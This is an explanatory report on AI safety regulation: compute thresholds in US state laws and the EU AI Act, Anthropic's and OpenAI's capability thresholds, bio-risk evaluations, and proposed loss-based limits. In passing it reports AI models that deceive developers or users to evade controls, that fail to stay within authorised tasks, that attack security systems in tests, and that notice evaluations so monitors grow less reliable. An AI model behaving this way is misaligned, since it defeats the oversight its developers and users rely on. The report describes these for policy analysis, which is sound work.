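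Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward). A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer".

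Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, including the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

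A large developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain, among other things:

- how the company decides which capabilities could cause a catastrophe, and what it does when a model has them
- how it uses outside assessors
- how it protects unreleased models from theft
- how it manages the risks of using its models inside the company.

The company must review the framework every year and publish its reasons within 30 days if it makes a significant change. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

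California's SB 53 sets the compute threshold and leaves each company to set all the later ones. The act requires no test and sets no pass mark, but a large developer that ignores its own framework breaks the law. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is no more than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be subject to it. The act sets no fine for a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident.

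SB 53's reporting duty is also narrower than it sounds. A "catastrophic risk" is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" require actual harm. If thieves copied a model's weights (its parameters) and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

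### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before California passed SB 53, and the act's first version relied more heavily on compute. It applied to companies that had spent over $100 million on compute to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). It also covered some models derived from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million (Mondaq, *New York's RAISE Act*).

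Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and removed the part about derived models. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

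New York's amended act, published by the State Senate, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its requirements for publishing a framework and reports are nearly the same as California's, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can write further rules and ask for more information, so New York can add reporting duties more easily than California can.

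| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Can the rules cover a model below the line? | Yes, if the Commission decides so | No | No |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

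Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. Its law goes further by requiring yearly outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect at the start of 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because a developer of advanced models will operate in all of them.

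### Washington against the states

President Trump wants to stop the states from regulating AI separately. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court (The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order*, 2025). The first target was Colorado's AI Act, which deals with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and has no compute threshold. In April 2026 the department joined a lawsuit against Colorado by Elon Musk's company xAI, and the state agreed not to enforce the act against xAI for the time being (Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group, reports that a court then blocked enforcement and that Colorado's lawmakers moved to replace the act with a narrower one. No similar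 suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act seems to have followed.

Congress is the larger threat to the state laws. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a bill to override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, they and others introduced the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes it as a national version of much of what the states require, including outside audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size. By September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would also override state laws but would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). None of these appears to have become law, so the state laws stand for now.

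### More ability from less counted compute

Training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI, a research group, explained why in a joint article with writers from Google DeepMind. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90–99% of the compute used to train a model, and more pretraining reliably made the model better. Developers have since found other ways to improve their models.

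One is reasoning training, in which a developer rewards a model for solving problems step by step. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1, which was probably built on GPT-4o. With reasoning training and more time to think, the score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, the set of very hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on a set of difficult mathematics problems. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute OpenAI had spent on pretraining GPT-4o, and Epoch AI thinks the same amount of additional pretraining would have made almost no difference.

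SB 53 and the RAISE Act count reasoning training, because their definitions include reinforcement learning, but they count every operation equally. Suppose one developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 5 × 10²⁴ for reasoning training, while another uses 1.1 × 10²⁶ for pretraining alone. The first model may well be more capable, but only the second exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold in both laws.

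Distillation causes a different problem, because much of the compute goes into another model. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. Suppose a developer uses a teacher with 2 trillion parameters to train the 70-billion-parameter model from the first table, again on 15 trillion tokens. The teacher only makes predictions on the student's data, which takes 2*ND* operations instead of 6*ND*.

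| What the regulator counts | Total operations | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Also the teacher's work on the student's data | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Also the teacher's own training | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

According to Epoch AI, current rules typically count only the first row. New York's original bill also tried to cover derived models. The amendments made the law simpler and more like California's, but they removed the provision that addressed distillation.

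Developers also use models to write training data, known as synthetic data. Microsoft's phi-4 used an unusually large amount, and generating it took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget. The EU counts this compute, Biden's order did not, and SB 53 does not mention it. Some models now build practice environments for other models, with tasks, tools and marking schemes, and it is hard to say how much of that compute belongs in the total. Developers may also train separate reward models to judge a new model's answers during reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI finds that the rules leave reward models out.

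A model can also improve after training ends if it uses more compute on each answer (inference-time compute) or gets access to tools such as a web browser. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, gives a Claude model access to a programmer's files and tools, which makes it much better at writing software without further training. Two companies could get very different abilities from the same model, even though its training compute would be the same for both.

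Finally, better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed halved every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take less than 10²⁵ in four years. A government worried about that ability could lower the threshold. But leading developers also use more compute each year, so a government that wants to cover only the leaders would have to raise it. California's SB 53 is aimed at the leaders. In the act, the legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and that these might need another law.

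Caputo worried that if pretraining stopped producing large gains, many more companies might catch up with the leaders and look for breakthroughs elsewhere. A regulator used to watching a few companies could then miss the dangerous one. He wanted governments to hire more experts, require more openness, and monitor other scarce inputs, such as specialised data or the chips used for inference. Pretraining has not stalled, and base models improved quickly in 2026. His warning about relying on a single input still holds, because a law based only on compute also fails to account for improvements in pretraining methods.

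### Choosing which models to examine

Epoch AI's article suggests that governments still use compute thresholds to choose which models to examine more closely, without expecting the thresholds to predict exactly what each model can do. The chosen models would then be tested for their capabilities. Compute is still easy to compare between companies, and the developers that use the most of it will probably continue to produce the most capable models.

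This is a good answer to the complaint that the threshold covers harmless models. Their developers do some unnecessary testing and paperwork, and the EU lets them argue for an exemption. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that the threshold misses dangerous models, because a later test cannot correct that mistake if nobody runs it. Epoch AI admits that compute may become a worse way to identify even the leading models.

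A model below the compute threshold is less likely to escape regulation in the EU than in California or New York, because the Commission can add it if its scientific panel issues an alert. The two states have no such power. Their laws will still cover OpenAI and the other largest developers, whose biggest models are likely to be well above 10²⁶ operations, but not a small distilled model from a company that has never trained a large one. A new company with a very large model and little revenue would also be exempt from most of the duties.

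The two states could partly fix this by applying the framework to every capable model from a large frontier developer, including its distilled ones. Epoch AI likewise suggests regulating organisations as well as models. That would not cover a company that distils someone else's model. The states would need a power like the Commission's to cover such companies.

The reply also depends on someone taking the closer look. In California and New York, that is mainly the developer, which follows its own framework and publishes a summary. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A rough proxy is good enough for deciding who must publish, but not for justifying a ban or certifying a model as safe.

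By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the law's definitions, including the compute threshold. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the calculation is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour compute over test scores. They do not include how well the threshold predicts danger, although the department must also consider recent evidence and could raise that question itself.

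## Thresholds on what a model can do

A compute threshold helps a government choose which models to examine, but someone still has to decide what to do about a model that turns out to be dangerous. Developers usually decide this in advance with a conditional rule. If a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place before the company releases the model or, in some cases, continues training it. In the poison gas example, X might be guiding someone with a chemistry degree through making nerve gas, and Y might be a filter that blocks such conversations.

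People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can agree on a rule that if a model can do X, the company must have safeguard Y in place. Someone who thinks no model will ever do X can accept the rule because it will cost very little, and someone who expects X next year gets a promise that the company will be ready. But the company has to find out whether the model can do X early enough to build Y, and it has to know whether Y works.

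### Anthropic's policy, step by step

Anthropic published its first policy of this kind in September 2023. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current in early December. It covers four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and AI that automates research.

The threat is a new chemical or biological weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The attacker Anthropic has in mind is a team with millions of dollars and scientists who recently finished PhDs at leading universities. Such a team can buy equipment and hire staff, but it doesn't have any of the few hundred people in the world who could design such a weapon and make it work.

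A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it in place of that expert at every stage, from designing the weapon to spreading it. Anthropic compares the model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023, which prevents a new model from seeming harmless merely because last year's was nearly as helpful. Anthropic calls this threshold CB-2 in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The lower threshold, CB-1, is for a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon.

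The policy does not name a test that determines whether a model has crossed either threshold. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about the evaluations it will use. In practice it combines several kinds of evaluation. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, it used expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model; trials of how much the model helps people with a task; and automated tests.

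The 2023 policy had a numerical margin for error. Anthropic repeated its tests whenever a model's effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms, had grown fourfold. The tests were supposed to identify a model while its effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that only just passed would therefore be tested again before it became dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence. It dropped the numerical margin, and the current policy has none. Anthropic now allows for error mainly by applying safeguards before it is sure that a model needs them.

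For CB-1, Anthropic promises to keep its current ASL-3 protections, or better ones. These include classifiers that block dangerous conversations, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security against theft. If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic will cover more kinds of use with protections that are at least as strong, and will advise governments on how to detect the most worrying routes to a weapon.

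The policy also contains a stricter recommendation for the whole industry. A developer whose model crosses CB-2 should make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this recommendation if its competitors do not.

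The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the directors. If a major reason for going ahead is that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision.

### What happened to the safety levels

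The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered systems such as chess programs, ASL-2 the general-purpose models of the time, and ASL-3 models with some dangerous abilities. Anthropic left the details of ASL-4 and higher levels for later. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

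In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) treated that first version as a measuring instrument. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so the policy assigned models a risk level based on test results. The instrument is valid if higher levels correspond to more risk, and reliable if different people would assign the same model the same level.

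Anthropic's safety levels had no upper limit, unlike biosafety levels, which stop at four. Kasirzadeh argued that this made the standard a moving target, because a company could postpone difficult safeguards to a level it had not yet defined. The open-ended scale also implied that safeguards could always keep up with the models, which may be false. The objection about moving targets is strong, although in 2023 nobody could have written good tests for abilities that no model had.

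Kasirzadeh also objected that the policy did not justify the figures in its definition of a catastrophe, which was, for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly caused. A company could argue for a higher death threshold to put its model in a lower level. The definition also left out harm that several models cause together and harm in which AI is one cause among many.

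These criticisms apply to the 2023 policy, and Anthropic has since changed most of the parts they criticized. Two weeks after Kasirzadeh's article, version 2.0 replaced the tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Version 3.0, in February 2026, stopped defining safety levels for future models because Anthropic had found lists of future controls too rigid. "ASL" now refers only to the protections in use today. The policy no longer defines a catastrophe by deaths or dollars. It also covers some indirect harm, such as an AI system making a later catastrophe more likely by manipulating how its successors are trained.

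Anthropic therefore dealt with unjustified numbers largely by removing them. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, it could deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Version 3.0 dropped the general promise to hold back. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development.

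Anthropic still promises to delay if it develops a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The worry about competitors is reasonable, but whether Anthropic must delay now depends partly on what other companies are doing, which no test of its own model can measure.

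### How few thresholds contain numbers

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels, "High" and "Critical", for each of three dangers. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. An internal group of experts reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide. OpenAI says it may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

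| Danger | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Numerical cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly helps someone with basic training | Gives such a person meaningful help | No |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Replaces a world-leading specialist | Enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat | No |
| Hacking | No separate threshold | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems | No |
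| Automated AI research | Replaces all research staff at up to about five times the cost, or doubles the pace of progress | Produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Yes |

The table gives numerical cut-offs only for AI research, where a company can observe its own progress. A similar measure for weapons would require counting how many people make with and without a model, which nobody can do ethically.

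Even these numbers are hard to apply. Suppose in a normal year developers use three times as much compute and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. In Anthropic's policy, doubling the pace means making two normal years of progress in one, so effective compute would have to grow 9 × 9, or 81, times. For a model to cross the threshold, it must also be plausible that AI caused much of the increase and that further acceleration is likely. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model does not cross the threshold if AI speeds up research but other causes slow it down by as much. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Five months earlier it had written that ruling out that a model had crossed a previous version of the threshold required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

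When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, it decided that the model had not crossed this threshold. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews the system cards of new models, disagreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He cited METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. METR's figure may not be the quantity in the policy, because faster research does not guarantee that the models themselves improve at double the pace. But if it is close, the threshold of 2 is well within the estimate's uncertainty, and whether the model is judged to have crossed it depends on who has the burden of proof. Later that month, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written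 news summary.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and new weapons

Anthropic also decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, a judgement that had become harder with each recent model. When it released Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic called its decision that the model had not crossed CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than before, and thought that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it decided "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2 either.

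Much of the evidence about Mythos 5.2 came from an exercise in which scientists worked with the model on difficult problems for up to 16 hours. One scenario concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another concerned rare earths. Experts then graded the reports. Mowshowitz quotes these results from the system card:

| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Highest feasibility score of any report so far | 3 out of 10 |
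| Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the reports without the model | 15 working days (8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Bacteriophage participants who said they could not have finished in time without it | 13 of 16 |
| Rare-earth participants who said the same | 14 of 16 |

The results are mixed. Sixteen hours is two working days, so by the graders' estimate the model made the work about seven times faster. But finishing the plans sooner does not produce a weapon if they are not feasible. Anthropic also found that the model cited research that was only superficially relevant and treated small variations on existing work as new ideas. The company concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which details matter.

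These results are uncertain. The 95% Wilson interval for 13 out of 16 is 57% to 93%, and it should be wider if participants in the same team influenced one another. The participants and graders also estimated what would have happened without the model, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with people who worked without it. The teams had significant trouble with the software and tools around the model, so the exercise may have underestimated what the model can do.

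Anthropic had many measurements, but none of them settled whether the model had reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees that it probably falls short, but he asks what higher score would have changed the answer. If the best report had scored 5 out of 10 for feasibility, outsiders could not have predicted Anthropic's decision. He also doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

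Anthropic can also change the threshold. It revised the definition of CB-2 on 26 May 2026, weeks before releasing Mythos 5, to match the threat more closely. The revision may well have improved the definition, but a company that can rewrite a threshold as its models approach it should show how each model would have fared under the old wording.

Automated tests would be quicker to repeat. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic depends mostly on tests that need many people, and reports finding no automated test for CB-2 more recent than May 2026. Anthropic released three Mythos models between June and November, which leaves little time to recruit scientists for each one. But software is better at grading a narrow task, such as designing an RNA sequence, than at judging whether a whole plan would work.

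The decision about CB-2 made less difference because Anthropic had already restricted the model. The company sells the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in biology and hacking, while organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser ones (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)).

Anthropic also adjusts its safeguards when no model has crossed a threshold. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because the filters were stopping too much harmless work. It continued to block requests in areas such as virology and toxicology. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on which obstacles to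 making a weapon a model has removed. These levels would make decisions between the two thresholds easier to predict, but they would need more tests, and the existing ones are already slow.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and alignment

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it over how it behaved in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developer and users intend. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

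OpenAI does not appear to have published the model's scores or the standard it missed. Alignment tests usually produce rates, such as the share of runs in which a model attacks a security system, so the evidence was probably partly numerical. Outsiders cannot tell whether the model narrowly missed a fixed limit or OpenAI's managers judged a range of results bad enough to block the release. The decision still shows that such tests can stop a company's planned release.

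Rules based only on what a model can do can miss a decline in safety. A model that crosses no new capability threshold could still be less safe than its predecessor because it deceives its users more often.

A company can also hold models back without citing a particular test result. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's policy has stated since April that the company may pause whenever it thinks appropriate. This gives the company flexibility, but outsiders cannot predict when it will pause.

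### How company thresholds enter European law

GovAI says company frameworks have provided a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. In the EU, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice links these frameworks to regulation. The Commission published the code in July 2025, and its safety and security chapter is for developers of models that pose a systemic risk under the AI Act.

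A company that signs the chapter must write a safety framework. It has to consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk it identifies, it defines a series of tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company must also allow a safety margin and explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead.

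The code therefore adopts the conditional rule but lets the company choose the thresholds. The main difference from a private policy is that the company gives a regulator, the EU AI Office, its full framework and, by the time it puts a model on the market, a report justifying its decision. The "measurable" requirement could be hard to meet. Whether a model can replace a world-leading weapons expert is a clear question, but the exercise with Mythos 5.2 suggests that nobody can yet measure the answer well.

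Signing the code is voluntary. Until harmonised standards exist, signatories can rely on the code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, and the Commission and the member states judged it adequate for that purpose in August 2025. But following the code does not conclusively prove compliance. The Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act, not for breaking the code alone, but it takes the company's commitments under the code into account when it sets the fine. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

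Regulators may end up enforcing a different document from Anthropic's public policy. The company addresses legal requirements, such as those of California's SB 53, in separate documents, and its system card for Mythos 5.1 refers to a "Frontier Compliance Framework" alongside the policy. This is understandable, since the laws define catastrophic risk differently from Anthropic. But once a government can punish a company for breaking its promises, the company has a reason to put its most ambitious promises in a document that no law covers.

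### The classified threshold

The US federal government has set its own capability threshold, a classified hacking threshold for "covered frontier models", in executive order 14409 of June 2026. This is again a conditional rule, but crossing the threshold triggers a government examination of up to 30 days rather than a particular safeguard. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer cannot run it to find out in advance whether its model will be covered.

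The order describes the arrangement as voluntary and says that it creates no licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) casts doubt on whether this is true in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. After that, a developer may not feel free to refuse a test.

The White House finalised its testing framework in August, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the administration had not released it. The administration was still refusing to give out information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

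There are good security reasons to keep part of the framework secret. The benchmark may contain unfixed software flaws, and publishing them would help attackers. A developer that knew the tasks and the threshold could train its model to score just below it. A foreign government could also learn which attacks American agencies consider most dangerous. These reasons justify keeping the tasks secret, and perhaps the exact threshold, but not the procedure, such as how a developer can challenge a mistake or what happens if the government finds a danger during the 30 days.

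They also do not explain why one official, the director of the NSA, should both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to correct this by using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a security centre run by the nonprofit MITRE, as outside assessors. These centres have secure buildings and experience with both AI and hacking, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. The extra step would take time and money, and the agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they approve cloud services for government use.

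The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to the most advanced models. The order contains no such criteria, so a company the government turns down cannot tell why. Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the benchmark.

The proposal for outside assessors addresses much of the case for secrecy, because people with security clearances can check a classified test without publishing it. It is less convincing on independence, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work. The assessors could probably catch a technical error in the benchmark, but they might find it harder to object if the director applied the threshold unfairly to a company that the government disliked.

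## Proposals to limit AI development by a shared measure

Most thresholds so far require a developer to report, test or add safeguards. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a stricter approach, in which AI companies would agree on a limit for pretraining loss and not develop models beyond it until they could monitor AI better. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before its developer trains it to do anything else. Anthropic responded twelve days later with its own figures and several objections. No company appears to have accepted a specific limit by early December, and OpenAI and Anthropic still disagreed about what to measure.

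### Calculating loss and perplexity

A language model reads a passage one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to turn these probabilities into a score. The tester looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each one, and averages the results. For *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

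loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose the passage has three tokens:

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0.693 |
| Second | 80% | 0.223 |
| Third | 10% | 2.303 |
| **Average (the loss)** | | **1.073** |

The perplexity is e^1.073, or about 2.9, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens at each step. Most of the loss comes from the third token, to which the model gave a low probability. If it had given that token 20%, the loss would have been 0.84. A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero on real text, because writers and programmers often have several reasonable ways to continue.

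As with a benchmark, the passage must be new to the model.

### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from learning to predict a very large amount of text, and that developers' other methods mostly harness that intelligence. OpenAI has tracked the measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has tested models on some of its internal code, which it keeps out of training.

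overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The third column converts each loss into a typical probability for the correct token (e^−loss, the geometric mean of the probabilities):

| Point in OpenAI's series | Loss | Typical probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | 2.5 |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% | 2.1 |
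| The range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50% | 2.0 |

Pachocki writes that he does not know what those further abilities will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A company can therefore use the scale to see that its new model is beyond anything it has tested before, but not whether the model is dangerous.

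*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of Pachocki's essay. Pachocki wants "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross these limits until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He expects such checks to become less reliable as loss falls, and models to notice more often that they are being tested.

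This is another conditional rule, which requires monitoring method Y to exist if loss reaches X. OpenAI can already measure loss to two decimal places, although Pachocki does not propose a value for X. Nobody has yet defined a test for Y, so a company that wanted to continue could argue that its latest monitor counted as a successor, and its competitors would have no agreed way to settle the dispute.

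Loss has one clear advantage over training compute. When a company finds a better training method, its model's loss falls even if it uses no more compute. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, revealed in December that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations. Those models are below the compute threshold in the California and New York laws.

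### The essays of 30 November

Eight days after Pachocki's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, set out the aim behind it in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how intelligent AI may become compared with people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. They write that they would give up on superintelligence if building it meant people lost control of their future, and they think every leading company should make the same commitment (Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

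The essay also disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, at what it called "a real competitive cost". But The Rupture Brief notes that Altman and Brockman name no outside body to check whether a company has kept to a limit.

Perplexity is also an odd way to compare a model's intelligence with people's. People are worse at guessing the next token than language models from several years ago, so no point on the scale corresponds to human ability. A company could agree to stop at 0.70, but it couldn't tell from that number how far ahead its model was of the people supervising it.

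On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed limiting the speed of AI development instead. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on improving later models. The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the quality of its alignment work (Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). According to Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman are more concerned with how much smarter than people it may become.

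A 14-day waiting period is easier to define than a limit on intelligence, because people already agree on how to measure time. But applying it still requires some measurement to decide which models advance the frontier.

### How much faster loss has fallen

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), by METR researchers, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures to calculate how quickly its models were improving. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Reducing loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take a developer about two years and nine months at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the later one. That is not much time to negotiate a limit or invent a new way to monitor AI.

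Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead, because each further drop in loss usually takes a larger increase in compute than the last. One possible explanation is that AI is now speeding up the research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and two years of human research took effect at once when it solved its problems in early 2026. If so, the fast decline may not last. Data from other companies would help test this, because a catch-up at OpenAI should not affect their figures.

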